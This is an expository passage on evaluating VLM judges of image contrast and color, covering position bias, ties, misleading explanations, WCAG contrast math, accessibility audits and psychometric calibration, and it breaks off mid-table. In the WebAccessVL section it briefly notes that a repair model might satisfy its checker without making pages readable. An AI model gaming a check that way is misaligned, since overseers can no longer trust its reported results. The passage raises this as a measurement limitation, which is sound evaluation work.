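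The two human raters were told to judge the stated criterion, not general attractiveness. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the paper's winner 81% of the time on the 47 questions where both raters also chose it, and 60% of the time on the 60 questions where at least one rater chose a different image. Some of the judges' apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. On ten questions, none of the 21 judges chose the paper's winner, and typically 17 of them chose the same other image. The raters saw six of these, and at least one rater agreed with the judges on four.

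### The criterion named

To examine further why removing the criterion reduced accuracy so little, Vu and colleagues replaced it with one from an unrelated paper on a larger set of 538 questions. Gemma-4-E4B changed 27% of its answers, but it also changed 15% when the researchers only reworded the original question. Its accuracy against the original answer key was 49% with either criterion. Again, the paper's own result may be the better one under both criteria.

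Vu and colleagues also compared where in the picture the model's attention went. When it answered ordinary questions about photographs, a new question moved its attention to a different region, but a new criterion moved it much less. They suggest that a criterion describes the whole of each image, so the model has to look everywhere whatever the criterion. Contrast and colorfulness also describe the whole image, so attention maps are unlikely to show which of the two a judge is using.

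A better test is a criterion-switch set, in which two criteria favor different images. Vu and colleagues propose one but haven't built it. For low-level properties it would be fairly easy to make. From each photograph, produce one version with more contrast and less saturation and another with more saturation and less contrast. Stretching contrast in RGB usually raises saturation too, so it is worth checking the results by calculation. Then ask about contrast and colorfulness in separate conversations. Four imaginary judges would get these scores on 100 such pairs:

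| Judge | Contrast correct | Colorfulness correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the criterion | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Always picks the more colorful image | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Picks its overall favorite, which has more contrast in half of the pairs | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Guesses | 50 | 50 | 25 |

The last two judges look the same on either question alone. Only the pairs with both answers correct show that one of them keeps the same preference whatever the criterion.

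Ordinary processed photographs make this test difficult because their good qualities tend to occur together, as do their faults. In the tone-mapping comparison, the models that Mehmood and colleagues tested cited haze and a washed-out look as faults when judging contrast, colorfulness and overall quality. That is reasonable, since haze reduces both contrast and color, but it means a judge can do well on all three criteria by detecting haze.

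### The order of the options

To test the effect of order on a question with three options, Vu and colleagues asked it three times, shifting the images one place each time, and matched each answer letter to its image. A judge that guesses picks the same image in every order half the time with two options, one time in nine with three, and one time in 64 with four. A judge that compares two edits and gives the same verdict in both orders 60% of the time is therefore barely more consistent than a guesser.

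A judge's accuracy can stay stable even when its answers change with the order of the options. Averaging over all the orders changed each judge's accuracy by less than four points, because the correct answers were spread over the positions and gains in one order offset losses in another. For the same reason, a common measure of position bias can fail to detect it. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests judges of written answers about images in several languages, defines the bias as the difference in accuracy between the two orders. If the better answer comes first in half of the pairs, a judge that always chooses the first answer would be right 50% of the time in either order, and its measured bias would be zero. Counting how often the verdict flips when the answers are swapped would reveal the bias.

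A position preference can also depend on the rest of the prompt, so a judge that passes an order test can fail once a sentence of context is added. Gemma-4-E4B didn't favor the last option on the 309 benchmark questions. On the larger set, where the prompt included the figure's caption, it chose the last option 51% of the time, although that option was correct only 39% of the time. It was right on 66% of the questions whose answer came last and on 41% of the others.

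The cause seems to be the position rather than the letter. When the researchers shifted the images by one place but left the letters where they were, Gemma-4-E4B chose the same position on 54% of questions and the same image on 37%. Removing the letters made almost no difference. *Where the Image Sits* (2026) describes how moving the image relative to the text in the prompt can also change a model's choice, and recommends averaging the model's option probabilities over two placements.

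The hardware can also change a model's answer. When Gemma-4-E4B ran on two types of graphics processor, its answers differed on 22% of the 538 questions, even with random sampling turned off. On many questions, its top answers must have had nearly equal probability.

Asking in every order and taking a vote lowered the accuracy of five of the six judges. When a judge named three different images in three orders, the vote had no winner, which counted as a wrong answer. Averaging the probabilities that the model assigned to each image worked much better, because probabilities, unlike votes, show how close each decision was. Averaging raised Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy by 9.7 points on the larger set, using an average of 2.8 calls per question. This method requires access to the probabilities, which not every commercial service offers.

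The other remedy was training. Vu and colleagues built VisionQ-Judge from Gemma-4-E4B using pairs of replies that differed only in the letter chosen, and they included every question in every order. Accuracy on questions from unseen papers rose from 50.4% to 61.0%. Without the reordering, the same training raised accuracy by only 2.0 points. When the images changed position, VisionQ-Judge kept choosing the same image more often than Gemma-4-E4B did, but it was no more sensitive to the criterion.

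### Showing the original image

Some criteria can't be judged without a reference. A judge that doesn't have the original can't tell which of two edits has the truer color, and may choose the more natural or vivid picture instead. Adding the original to the *VisionQ* questions helped the five larger judges, whereas restoring the full wording of shortened questions changed accuracy by less than three points. On one 3D reconstruction question, two of the six judges chose the paper's winner without the reference, and all six chose it with the reference.

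The reference also helped people. On the 79 questions that came with one, one rater's agreement with the answer key rose from 58% to 65% and the other's from 43% to 56%. Both had already answered the same questions without the reference, so some of the gain may come from seeing them a second time. The smallest judge did worse with the reference, perhaps because the extra pictures confused it. Vu and colleagues put the reference in a separate row and told the judges not to pick it.

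A model given a reference image may not compare against it. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models received a picture of an animal beside a version with an extra leg and had to say whether the two had the same number of legs. They did no better than guessing. Those models are at least a year and a half old, but it is still worth including some pairs with a known change to check for this.

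### Scores, choices and ties

A judge can score each image separately or compare two directly, and the format can matter more than the choice of model. Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B both ways on edited images in *GenArena*. Its separate scores matched people's preferences in 58% of pairs, and its direct comparisons matched them in 84%. Separate scores can be equal, which hides small differences. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports this problem for GPT-5 as a judge of text. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, it declared only 3.9% of pairs a tie, even though the prompt allowed ties.

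When a direct comparison doesn't allow "about the same" as an answer, the judge has to name a winner even for two identical images. Allowing it requires a standard for how large a difference must be to count, and the judge's standard may differ from people's.

In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared human and VLM judgments on 60 pairs of generated images. Three people and three VLMs judged which image more strongly expressed a cultural value, such as equality or individualism, or whether the two were about the same. Each model judged every pair in both left–right orders, and its answer counted only if the two matched. The human majority answered "about the same" for 30 pairs, and the model majority did so for 5. The two majorities agreed on 23 pairs (38%), choosing the same image for 22 and a tie for one. The other four pairs that the model majority called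 ties were pairs that the human majority did not call a tie.

The models in *GenArena* had the opposite fault. Li and colleagues gave their judge a tie option on pairs of images that people had already compared. It chose "tie" for 38–39% of the pairs in which people saw a clear winner. With those ties counted as errors, its accuracy on such pairs was 54.9%, compared with 83.9% when it had to pick a winner. Counting ties as errors favors forced choice a little, because about 89% of the verdicts the judge did give were correct. But if its other verdicts stayed the same under forced choice, it was right on about three quarters of the pairs it had called ties. It could therefore often detect a difference even when it answered "tie", like the cautious observer in signal detection theory. Li and colleagues therefore make the judge choose, show it each pair in both orders, and record a tie when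 the two choices conflict.

The numbers from the study of cultural values don't transfer directly to low-level properties. Nobody can compute how strongly an image expresses equality, and the three people agreed on only 54% of pairs, so "about the same" may often have meant "hard to say". Contrast can be measured, so two images can have exactly the same contrast or differ by a known amount that people can't see. A model that detects smaller differences than people can could be right to name a winner where people see none, although it would be a poor judge of visible difference. The tendency to name a winner could still affect judgments of contrast, but *GenArena* shows that a judge can favor either winners or ties.

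A test of this tendency in a contrast judge can include identical copies and pairs with small known differences, and offer people and the model the same three answers. "About the same" should be the usual answer to the copies. The test needs several people, because people differ in how often they choose such an answer. In *VisionQ*, one rater answered "cannot tell" on 30% of questions and the other on 1%. If the judge's answers conflict when the image order is swapped, recording the conflict as a tie also needs a check, because a judge with a strong preference for the right-hand image will produce conflicts even when the difference is easy to see.

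Some researchers treat a small gap between two scores as a tie. In *Autoregressive Mosaics* (2026), two people tended to call a pair of images equal when a VLM judge's scores for them were close. Results in *ReFigBench* (2026), which concerns redrawn scientific figures, were less encouraging. The judge agreed with people 51–53% of the time over three possible answers, whether the cutoff for a tie was 0, 2 or 5 points. Cohen's kappa was 0.25 to 0.28, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

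A yes/no question avoids the tie option but brings back response bias. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), models became more inclined to say "yes" as the animals in a pair of images became harder to tell apart.

### Text beside the image

Judges often receive text along with an image, such as a caption, an editing instruction or another model's explanation, and the text can outweigh the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that giving judges the image improved their accuracy by less than 3 points on one benchmark of written answers and less than 5 on another. The judges preferred the more informative answer even when it was wrong.

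Judges can also fail to use what they see, as in the experiment by Park and colleagues with answers that misdescribed an image. Those answers got visual details wrong, such as an object's color, but kept their fluent reasoning. A second version had faulty reasoning as well. Judges preferred the correct answer to the doubly damaged one more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell by over 10 points when only the visual detail was wrong. The researchers then asked each judge directly about that detail:

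| Judge | Wrong verdicts | Detail also wrong when asked directly | Detail right when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Perception-Judge, trained from Flex-Judge | 14.3% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Park and colleagues propose Perception-Judge as a remedy. They trained it by reinforcement learning on about 3,000 examples, giving the highest reward for ranking the correct answer first, the one with a wrong detail second and the one damaged in two ways last. It made fewer errors of both kinds. Training on the altered answers improved its general ability less. In a comparison with 10,000 training examples, the correlation with human scores on a broad benchmark rose from 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.45 after training on ordinary preference data.

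A short explanation can mislead a judge. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, kept the image, question and answer fixed and changed only the explanation. Their 14 judges assessed 96 wrong and 84 correct answers to questions about medical images, charts and pictures that often mislead models. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42% of the wrong answers and 23% of the correct ones. With a short, ordinary explanation, they rejected 30% and 13%. They became more willing to accept any answer, while their average d′ didn't clearly change. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden most of the effect.

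Explanations led judges to accept more wrong answers only when they supported the answer given. Generic text with no relevant content made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from another question made them much stricter. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect as plain ones. Open models showed the largest increase in wrong answers accepted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was present.

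Marks on the image can have a similar effect. In a separate test, 12 judges rejected 73% of wrong answers about objects in photographs. They rejected 58% when an explanation was added, and 50% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object named in the answer. An arrow or box marking an edit could therefore make a judge more likely to agree that the edit worked.

Cai, Wang and colleagues tried five changes to the prompt, and two helped most. Telling the judge to be conservative raised its rejection of wrong answers by 25% in relative terms, and making it answer the question itself first raised it by 13%. The results varied by model. The conservative instruction raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate by 23 percentage points but lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by 1 point.

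These experiments used written answers, so they don't show how much a caption would affect a judge's comparison of contrast in two photographs. The simplest precaution is to leave out file names, editing instructions and descriptions of what an edit was meant to do. If the judge needs such text, its effect can be measured with pairs in which half of the "edited" images have more contrast than the originals and half are exact copies. The judge compares each pair twice, once with the note "contrast increased" and once without it. If the note raises hits and false alarms together and leaves d′ unchanged, it has made the judge more likely to report an increase in contrast but no better at detecting one.

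## Computing the property instead of asking a model

Careful prompting can make a model's verdict more reliable, but software can check some criteria without a model. For example, it can read the color of a flat button directly from the file, so image order and misleading captions can't change the answer. It is harder to decide which criteria a calculation can settle, because many combine a measurable part with one that depends on what people see or what the picture shows.

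### Sorting the criteria

| Criterion | What software can compute | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The button has the brand's color code | The pixel value or the value in the page's code | Nothing, if the color profile is known |
| The label meets the web contrast rule | The ratio of two luminances | Whether the label is easy to read |
| The edit left the background's colors alone | ΔE00 at each pixel of two aligned images | Whether people would notice a difference close to the threshold |
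| The caption is readable over the photograph | The ratio around each letter | How many weak spots a reader can tolerate |
| The two walls look equally light | The luminance of each wall | How the surroundings change their apparent lightness |
| The color suits the fruit | The color itself | What the fruit is and what colors it usually has |

The questions in the first three rows are mostly physical. In the last two, the measurement is easy but does little to answer the question. Text over a photograph falls in between. Software can find the letter with the lowest contrast, but the texture behind the words also makes them harder to read.

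The third row depends heavily on the two images being aligned. If an image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every black pixel becomes white and every white pixel becomes black. ΔE00 is then 100 everywhere, although the two images look the same. In photographs, a shift causes smaller errors of this kind along every sharp edge. Software therefore has to line the images up first, and averaging over small areas before comparing them makes the result less sensitive to any remaining shift.

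### The web contrast ratio

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) contain the most widely used contrast test. W3C, the standards body for the web, publishes them, and accessibility laws in many countries refer to them. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* gives the formula:

contrast ratio = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)

The contrast ratio is (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05), where L1 is the luminance of the lighter color and L2 that of the darker one, both as fractions of white's luminance. Ordinary text needs a ratio of at least 4.5. Large text (at least 18 points, or 14 points in bold) needs only 3. The 0.05 represents the stray light that a screen reflects in typical viewing. It also keeps the ratio finite when the darker color is black, so black on white has a ratio of 1.05 / 0.05, or 21.

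For text on a white page, L1 is 1 and only the text color matters. Web code writes a gray with 119 in every channel as #777777:

| Text color | Pixel value | Luminance | Ratio on white | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| #767676 | 118 | 0.1812 | 4.54 | Passes |
| #777777 | 119 | 0.1845 | 4.48 | Fails |
| #808080 | 128 | 0.2159 | 3.95 | Fails, but large text passes |

The first two grays differ by a single 8-bit step (a ΔE00 of about 0.4), and few people could tell them apart. An observer who can't see the difference has no basis for passing one and failing the other. The rule is a physical test with an exact cutoff, so a VLM that estimates contrast visually is the wrong tool for applying it.

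Software that computes contrast can still give the wrong result if it rounds. Several contrast checkers used to pass #777777 text on white because they rounded its ratio of 4.48 up to the required 4.5. In 2016 the group that maintains the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines agreed that rounding is not allowed, and W3C now gives 4.499 as an example of a ratio that fails.

Applying the rule still takes some understanding of the page. Logos, decoration and inactive buttons are exempt, and so is a street sign that happens to appear in a photograph. Software can calculate the sign's contrast without recognizing that the sign is exempt.

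### The ratio as a model of legibility

W3C based its minimum contrast ratio of 4.5 partly on human vision. Older display standards recommended a ratio of at least 3 for people with normal sight. People with 20/40 vision, which is common at around age 80, have lower contrast sensitivity by a factor of about 1.5, so the minimum for them is 3 × 1.5, or 4.5. The same reasoning gives a stricter minimum of 7 for 20/80 vision. These minimums are rough allowances for the average person at each level of sight and don't predict how easily a particular person will read a particular line.

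WebAIM, an accessibility organization, lists four color pairs with contrast ratios of almost exactly 4.5, including dark blue on mid-gray and red on yellow, and notes that many people find some of them hard to read. Readability also depends on the size and thickness of the letters, which the formula doesn't account for, apart from the lower required ratio for large text.

Two color pairs with nearly the same contrast ratio can differ in lightness by different amounts. The gray #767676 on white has a ratio of 4.54 and a difference of about 50 on the L* scale. The gray #898989 on the near-black #222222 has a ratio of 4.55 but a difference of only about 44. L* doesn't measure legibility, but the example shows that a minimum ratio chosen for dark text on white may be more lenient in a dark interface.

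The main proposed replacement for the WCAG 2 contrast rule is the Accessible Perceptual Contrast Algorithm (APCA). In *APCA is dead*, the blogger aeop quotes APCA's developer, who writes as Myndex, arguing that the WCAG 2 rule dates from a time of cathode-ray screens and a few standard fonts, before smartphones. APCA appeared in early drafts of WCAG 3 as exploratory material. Roselli (2026) reports in *WCAG3 Contrast as of April 2026* that the working group removed it from the July 2023 draft because it hadn't won enough support. In *Tuttle and Buttle*, Myndex blames "obstructionists" and writes that development continues at a nonprofit, Inclusive Reading Technologies.

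W3C has not chosen a contrast measure for *Text contrast sufficient (minimum)*, a draft requirement for WCAG 3, but assumes that the measure will take text size and weight into account. For now, a page can pass the current test and still be tiring to read, so a designer who cares about legibility can ask about it separately.

### Spotting changes in web pages

Programmers increasingly use models to check that an edit to a web page changed what it should and nothing else. In *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 VLMs on this task. They changed one property of one element in a page's code, such as a button's shade, its opacity or the direction of a color gradient, and took screenshots before and after. This gave 3,900 pairs covering 13 kinds of change in three sizes, and they added 500 pairs of identical screenshots.

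The prompt told the models that a change might have been made and asked them to list every difference they could see. A language model then compared each list with the record of the real change. It accepted loose descriptions, so "the button became paler" counted for a drop in opacity. A majority of three human reviewers agreed with its decision in 97% of a sample of 477 cases. Six of the models show the range of results:

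| Model | Real changes found | Smallest changes found | Identical pairs called identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 22.7% | 98.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.4% | 18.6% | 87.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.2% | 21.8% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.5% | 12.2% | 99.6% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 17.1% | 9.3% | 75.8% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 4.2% | 3.8% | 100% |

The last column is needed to interpret the others. InternVL3.5 reported no changes in identical pairs because it almost never reported a change at all, while GLM-4.6V-Flash reported changes in about a quarter of those pairs.

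The best result for any model depended heavily on the kind of change. It was 87.0% when a row of items moved, 70.3% when the wording changed, 58.3% for opacity and 26.7% for gradients. The 58.3% came from Kimi K2.5, which was also more likely than the other leading models to report changes that weren't there. Models can often find a change in wording by reading both versions, but switching a gradient's direction from left-to-right to top-to-bottom leaves the text and layout unchanged.

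The share of the page's pixels that changed didn't predict which kinds of change were easy to find (r = −0.08). With only 13 kinds, though, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Counting changed pixels also doesn't measure how visible a change is, since a faint tint over a large area changes many pixels by very little.

A simple program that subtracts one screenshot from the other would get a perfect score on this test for whether something changed and where. The researchers kept only pairs whose pixels differed inside the altered element and nowhere else, and the 500 control pairs were identical pixel for pixel. The models' low scores are weaker evidence of how they compare with people, because the study had no human participants and accepted any change in the pixels, however faint, so some of the smallest changes may be invisible to people too.

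Pixel subtraction can't show whether a changed region has a new opacity or a new shade, or whether the change is an improvement. On live pages, advertisements, animations and small differences in how browsers draw letters also change pixels, so a program that reports every difference would report many irrelevant changes. It makes sense to let software find the changed region and have a VLM describe an enlarged crop of it, although *DiffSpot* did not test this combination.

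### Accessibility audits

Rule-based software can easily calculate a contrast ratio, but evidence from real audits leaves it unclear whether such software finds nearly every failure. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) compared several automated methods with experts' accessibility reports on 24 pages from 11 scholarly websites. The test set had 250 combinations of a page and a requirement, and the experts had reported a problem in 78 of them.

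The rule-based method was axe-core, a widely used checker. The VLM received a screenshot and a description of the page's structure, in some runs with hints from simple rules about how many suspicious elements the page contained. The agents were models that could also operate the page in a browser, read its code and call a tool that measures contrast. All the VLM and agent runs in this table used GPT-5.5:

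| Method | Text contrast (5 problems) | Contrast of icons and controls (1) | Meaning conveyed by color alone (1) | All problems (78) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| axe-core | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 | 90% |
| VLM | 4 | 1 | 0 | 52 | 61% |
| VLM with hints | 2 | 1 | 0 | 58 | 64% |
| VLM, one requirement at a time | 4 | 1 | 0 | 46 | 62% |
| Agents | 3 | 1 | 0 | 67 | 86% recall, 56% precision |

The VLM found four of the five text-contrast problems and axe-core found one, but these counts don't show that a VLM detects poor contrast better than a calculation does. They leave out false reports, so a method that reported poor contrast on every page would score five out of five. Precision, the share of a method's reports that matched the experts', does take false reports into account. A report also counted as correct if it named the right requirement on the right page, even if it pointed to the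 wrong piece of text. With only five cases, the difference between finding three and finding four is too small to be meaningful.

Axe-core's count may be low partly because it usually refers text over images and gradients to a human reviewer instead of failing it, since it can't determine a single background color. The pages were also saved copies, which may have differed from the versions the experts examined. Mishra and colleagues don't say which of the five problems involved such cases.

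Giving the agents a tool to measure contrast didn't clearly improve their results on contrast problems. Their large advantage was on keyboard problems, where they found nine of ten, while axe-core and the VLM without hints found none. Some of these problems can be found without operating the page, since GPT-5.5 with hints found two of the ten and Claude Sonnet 5 with hints found four. Auditing all 250 combinations cost an estimated $6.38 with the plain VLM and about $64 with GPT-5.5 agents, so the agents are an expensive way to check a color pair.

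Among VLMs that received the hints, Gemini 3.5 Flash found all five text-contrast problems and GLM-5.2 found none. Only Claude Sonnet 5 found the case in which color alone conveyed the meaning. Software can list the colors on a page, but it can't easily detect that a red outline is the only sign of a required field.

The precision figures are probably too low for all the methods, because a report may leave out real problems. The researchers marked 27 of the agents' 53 unmatched findings as possible discoveries. If all 27 were real, the agents' precision would rise from 56% to 78%, but nobody independent has checked them.

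### Combining formulas and models

Mishra and colleagues propose running the rule-based checks first, then a VLM on questions that need context, and finally browser operations on whatever remains unresolved. They haven't tested this order, but they did combine the results of the agents and the plain VLM after the fact. Accepting every finding from either would have caught 74 of the 78 problems but added 63 findings that the experts hadn't reported. Accepting only findings on which both agreed would have caught 45 problems and added 23 findings that the experts hadn't reported.

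Another design uses formulas for one part of the score and a VLM for another. *WebRISE* (2026), a benchmark of web pages written by models, calculates text contrast against the WCAG limits of 4.5 and 3 and uses formulas to measure layout alignment. When there is a reference page, it also compares the two color palettes. A VLM rates qualities that are hard to put into a formula, such as the balance of empty space, the clarity of the visual hierarchy and the overall polish. Appearance has the most weight when the model wrote the page from a text description, and layout and color fidelity have the most when it worked from a picture.

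On 300 pages, the combined score agreed with the majority of human raters with a kappa of 0.69, fairly close to the 0.77 between two people. Because the comparison covers only the combined score, it doesn't show how much the formulas contributed, or whether the VLM alone would have agreed with people just as well.

A formula can also check a model's work. In *WebAccessVL* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a rule-based checker lists a page's accessibility failures, and a VLM rewrites the code to fix them. The checker then tests the new version and returns any remaining failures. Over 1,000 pages, text-contrast failures fell from 1,525 to 142.

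The second check is useful because repairs can introduce new errors. To fix pale text, the model sometimes darkened both the text and its background, which produced another pair with too little contrast. For the best model, repeating the check and repair reduced the average number of failures of all kinds from 0.35 to 0.21 per page. However, the same checker supplied the feedback and measured the result, so the model could have satisfied the checker without making every page easier to read.

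Without special training, GPT-4o gained almost nothing from a screenshot of the page. It left an average of 2.93 failures per page with only the code and 2.92 with the screenshot as well. After training on corrected pages, a vision version of Llama 3.2 left 0.45, compared with 1.12 for the text-only version. The text-only version is smaller, so some of this gain may come from model size rather than vision.

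### Models that measure pixels

Some models can measure an image by writing and running code. In *PyVision* (2025), a model given a spot-the-difference puzzle wrote a program that subtracted one picture from the other and displayed the result. The model could also plot how many pixels an image has at each intensity, which is a reasonable way to examine lighting and contrast. Using code makes the model's answer easier to check, because a person can read the program and run it again.

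There is little evidence that tools improve judgments of color and contrast in particular. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) describes ReVPT, a method that trains models to use tools for zooming, finding objects and edges, and estimating depth. ReVPT notably improved scores on visual perception benchmarks, especially for models with about 2 billion parameters, but none of its tools measures color. Analysis tools are only a possible explanation for o3's high score on color shares in *ColorBench*, and the accessibility agents did not clearly benefit from their contrast tool.

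A likely reason is that choosing which pixels or colors to compare is usually harder than the arithmetic. If the model chooses the wrong pair, even a correct formula gives a precise but useless number.

Vaughan and Ortiz Suarez (2026), in *Colour Contrast on the Web*, applied the WCAG formula to 4,327 color pairs from the code of 240 home pages and found that 40.9% had a contrast ratio below 4.5. Their program didn't render the pages, and it assumed a white background when the code gave a text color without one. Seven of the ten lowest-scoring sites listed have a worst ratio of 1.0, which would mean invisible text, but those sites much more likely put white text on a dark background defined elsewhere. The program also counted colors that may never appear on screen, so the 40.9% describes declared color pairs, not what visitors see.

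Measuring the screenshot instead avoids these errors but introduces others. Browsers use antialiasing to smooth the edges of letters, blending the text color with the background. A pixel half covered by a #767676 letter on white has a value of about 187, and its contrast ratio with the background is 1.9 instead of 4.54. A thin font may have no fully covered pixels, so even the darkest one gives too low a ratio. W3C therefore tells testers to take the colors from the page's code. That gives the correct result under the rule, but W3C also warns that thin letters can pass and still look much fainter than their declared color, so the screenshot is better evidence of how the text looks.

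A gradient has no single background color to measure contrast against. Suppose a button with white text shades from gray 80 on the left to gray 150 on the right. The contrast ratio is 8.1 at the left end and 3.0 at the right. The average gray, 115, gives a ratio of 4.7, so a tool that averages the background passes the button even though the text at the right end fails. Checking the ratio along the whole line of text catches the failure.

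In photographs, the usual problem is choosing which pixels to measure. If a model measures a sofa by drawing a rectangle around it, the rectangle also includes some of the wall. If the sofa has a pixel value of 100, the wall has a value of 230, and the wall fills a fifth of the rectangle, the average is 126. That makes the sofa appear about 10 units of L* lighter than it is, a far larger difference than many edits make. The median is still 100, because most of the pixels belong to the sofa. The median won't help if the rectangle is around the wrong object, so the tool should also return a crop of the pixels it measured.

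## Calibrating a judge against human thresholds

Software can calculate how much an edit changed a photograph, but only people can establish whether the change is visible. A VLM judge can replace most of those people if its answers are first calibrated against theirs. Calibrating a judge means asking it and a group of people the same forced-choice questions about the same images, then comparing their psychometric functions.

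An online shop that photographs its products against plain backdrops might want a judge to confirm that its export software causes "no visible difference" in the backdrop's color. For flat colors the shop could compute ΔE00 instead, which makes the example useful because the exact size of every difference is available.

### Building the image pairs

The criterion should be a question about appearance that specifies the viewer. The shop asks whether a person with normal color vision would notice a difference between two backdrops shown side by side on a calibrated sRGB display, viewed from 60 centimeters with no time limit. These details affect the human threshold, as do the size of the patches and the gray around them, so the shop fixes them all before collecting data.

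The image pairs need graded differences that cover the steep part of both curves, and a quick pilot with the judge helps find that range. The shop uses ΔE00 values of 0, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 4 and 5, plus some obvious differences of about 20. Changing a mid-gray by one pixel value gives a ΔE00 of about 0.4, so many intended differences can't be produced exactly, and the analysis should use the ΔE00 of the rounded colors. The pairs should include several base colors and changes in lightness, chroma and hue, because a judge may be weak on one of them. For photographs, where ΔE00 is less reliable, the levels can be settings of the edit itself, such as 5%, 10% and 20% more saturation.

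Each trial shows a reference patch and two candidates, one of which matches the reference. The observer must pick the one that differs, so guessing is correct 50% of the time. On the zero-difference trials both candidates match, so any preference for one position shows up in the choices. The shop also asks its production question, "Is there a visible difference?", about the same colors. The forced choice measures what the judge can detect, and the production question shows what it reports, including false alarms on identical pairs.

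### Collecting the answers

In the VPA-JND study, Chen and colleagues trained each human participant on ten images, then quizzed them on 20 more. To pass, at least 70% of a participant's settings had to fall within 1.5 times the limits of a range set by experts. This checks that participants understand the task, but it can also exclude people who understand it and have unusual eyesight, which makes the group look more uniform than the public. Testing participants on obvious differences instead avoids this problem.

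Such easy trials, called catch trials, also measure lapses, but a few aren't enough. In *Psychophysics with children*, most participants made no errors on 16 catch trials. One error in 16 corresponds to a lapse rate of 12.5%, because an inattentive person guesses right half the time. Someone who loses attention on 5% of trials would still get all 16 right about two-thirds of the time.

In the same study, fitting a whole psychometric function to data from observers who lapse gave less biased thresholds than averaging a staircase's turning points or using the best estimate from QUEST, a procedure that picks each trial's difficulty from the earlier answers. This was true even with the lapse rate fixed at zero in the fit. A staircase can still choose the trials efficiently, but the threshold should come from a curve fitted to all of them.

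The judge answers the same questions as the human participants. It sees each pair of images in both orders and with several question wordings, using separate conversations and neutral file names. Unreadable replies count as errors but are also recorded separately, because a clearer output format may fix them.

### Fitting the two curves

A convenient form of the psychometric function for a two-option forced choice is

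P(x) = 0.5 + (0.5 − λ)(1 − 2^(−(x/T)^β))

T is the threshold, β sets the steepness and λ is again the lapse rate. When λ is zero, the curve reaches 75% correct at T. When λ is 4% and β is 2, the 75% point is 6% above T, so the analysis should use the same definition of the threshold for people and the judge.

Including a lapse rate matters more than choosing its exact value. *Stereoscopic Vision in the Absence of the Lateral Occipital Cortex*, a study of 3D vision, assumed a rate of 1% and found that leaving it out made a few thresholds far too large.

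The same study used a bootstrap to calculate confidence intervals for quantities without a simple formula. It generated artificial data from the fitted curve, fitted a new curve to them, and repeated this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. *Perception of saccadic reaction time*, which used a two-option forced choice, also ran 10,000 rounds. For a judge, each round should resample whole image sets, with all the answers about them, because answers about the same set are not independent. If the judge answers the same 100 image sets in two orders and four wordings, there are 800 answers but only 100 independent sets.

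The shop's results might look like this, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold T (ΔE00) | 1.0 (0.88–1.14) | 2.5 (2.19–2.85) |
| Slope β | 2.0 (1.4–2.6) | 2.0 (1.4–2.6) |
| First candidate chosen when both match | 52% (45–59%) | 64% (57–70%) |
| Errors on obvious differences | 1.0% (0.3–2.9%) | 0% (0–1.3%) |

The judge needs a difference two and a half times as large as people need. The slopes are equal, so the two curves have the same shape once you allow for the thresholds. A judge with the same threshold but a slope of 1 would be unreliable over a much wider range of differences, and would need a ΔE00 of 10 instead of 5 to reach 97% correct. The judge is also biased toward the first candidate, so the shop should keep showing it each pair in both orders.

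A fair comparison treats people and models similarly. *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) used pictures that could be seen as a duck or a rabbit, and simulated 19 observers from each image classifier to match its 19 human participants. It fitted a curve to each observer and averaged the biases and slopes. This makes the averages comparable but not the spreads, because people differ in eyesight while simulated observers from one classifier differ only by chance.

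### What "no visible difference" hides

Correcting the two curves for guessing gives the proportion of trials on which each observer really detects the difference:

| ΔE00 | People detect it | Judge detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 3% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 22% |
| 2.0 | 94% | 36% |
| 2.5 | 99% | 50% |
| 3.0 | 99.8% | 63% |
| 5.0 | 100% | 94% |

Suppose the shop checks 600 exported backdrops, 100 at each of the first six levels, and the judge reports a difference exactly when it detects one. It passes about 416 as having "no visible difference", which means only that any difference was too small for it to detect. A typical person comparing the images side by side would see a difference in about 268 of those 416.

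A judge that is more sensitive than people makes the opposite error. With a threshold of 0.4 and the same slope, it would flag about 565 of the 600 backdrops, including about 134 that would look fine to a typical person, and the shop would pay for unnecessary fixes. Telling this judge to ignore differences that people can't see is risky, because its estimate of the human threshold may be wrong. It is safer to have it rate the size of each difference, then use the human data to choose the rating at which the shop rejects an image.

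### How many trials to collect

The following intervals assume six difference levels between half and twice the observer's own threshold, a slope estimated from the same data and no lapses:

| Trials per level | Total trials | Interval for a threshold of 1.0 | Interval for a threshold of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 0.75–1.34 | 1.87–3.35 |
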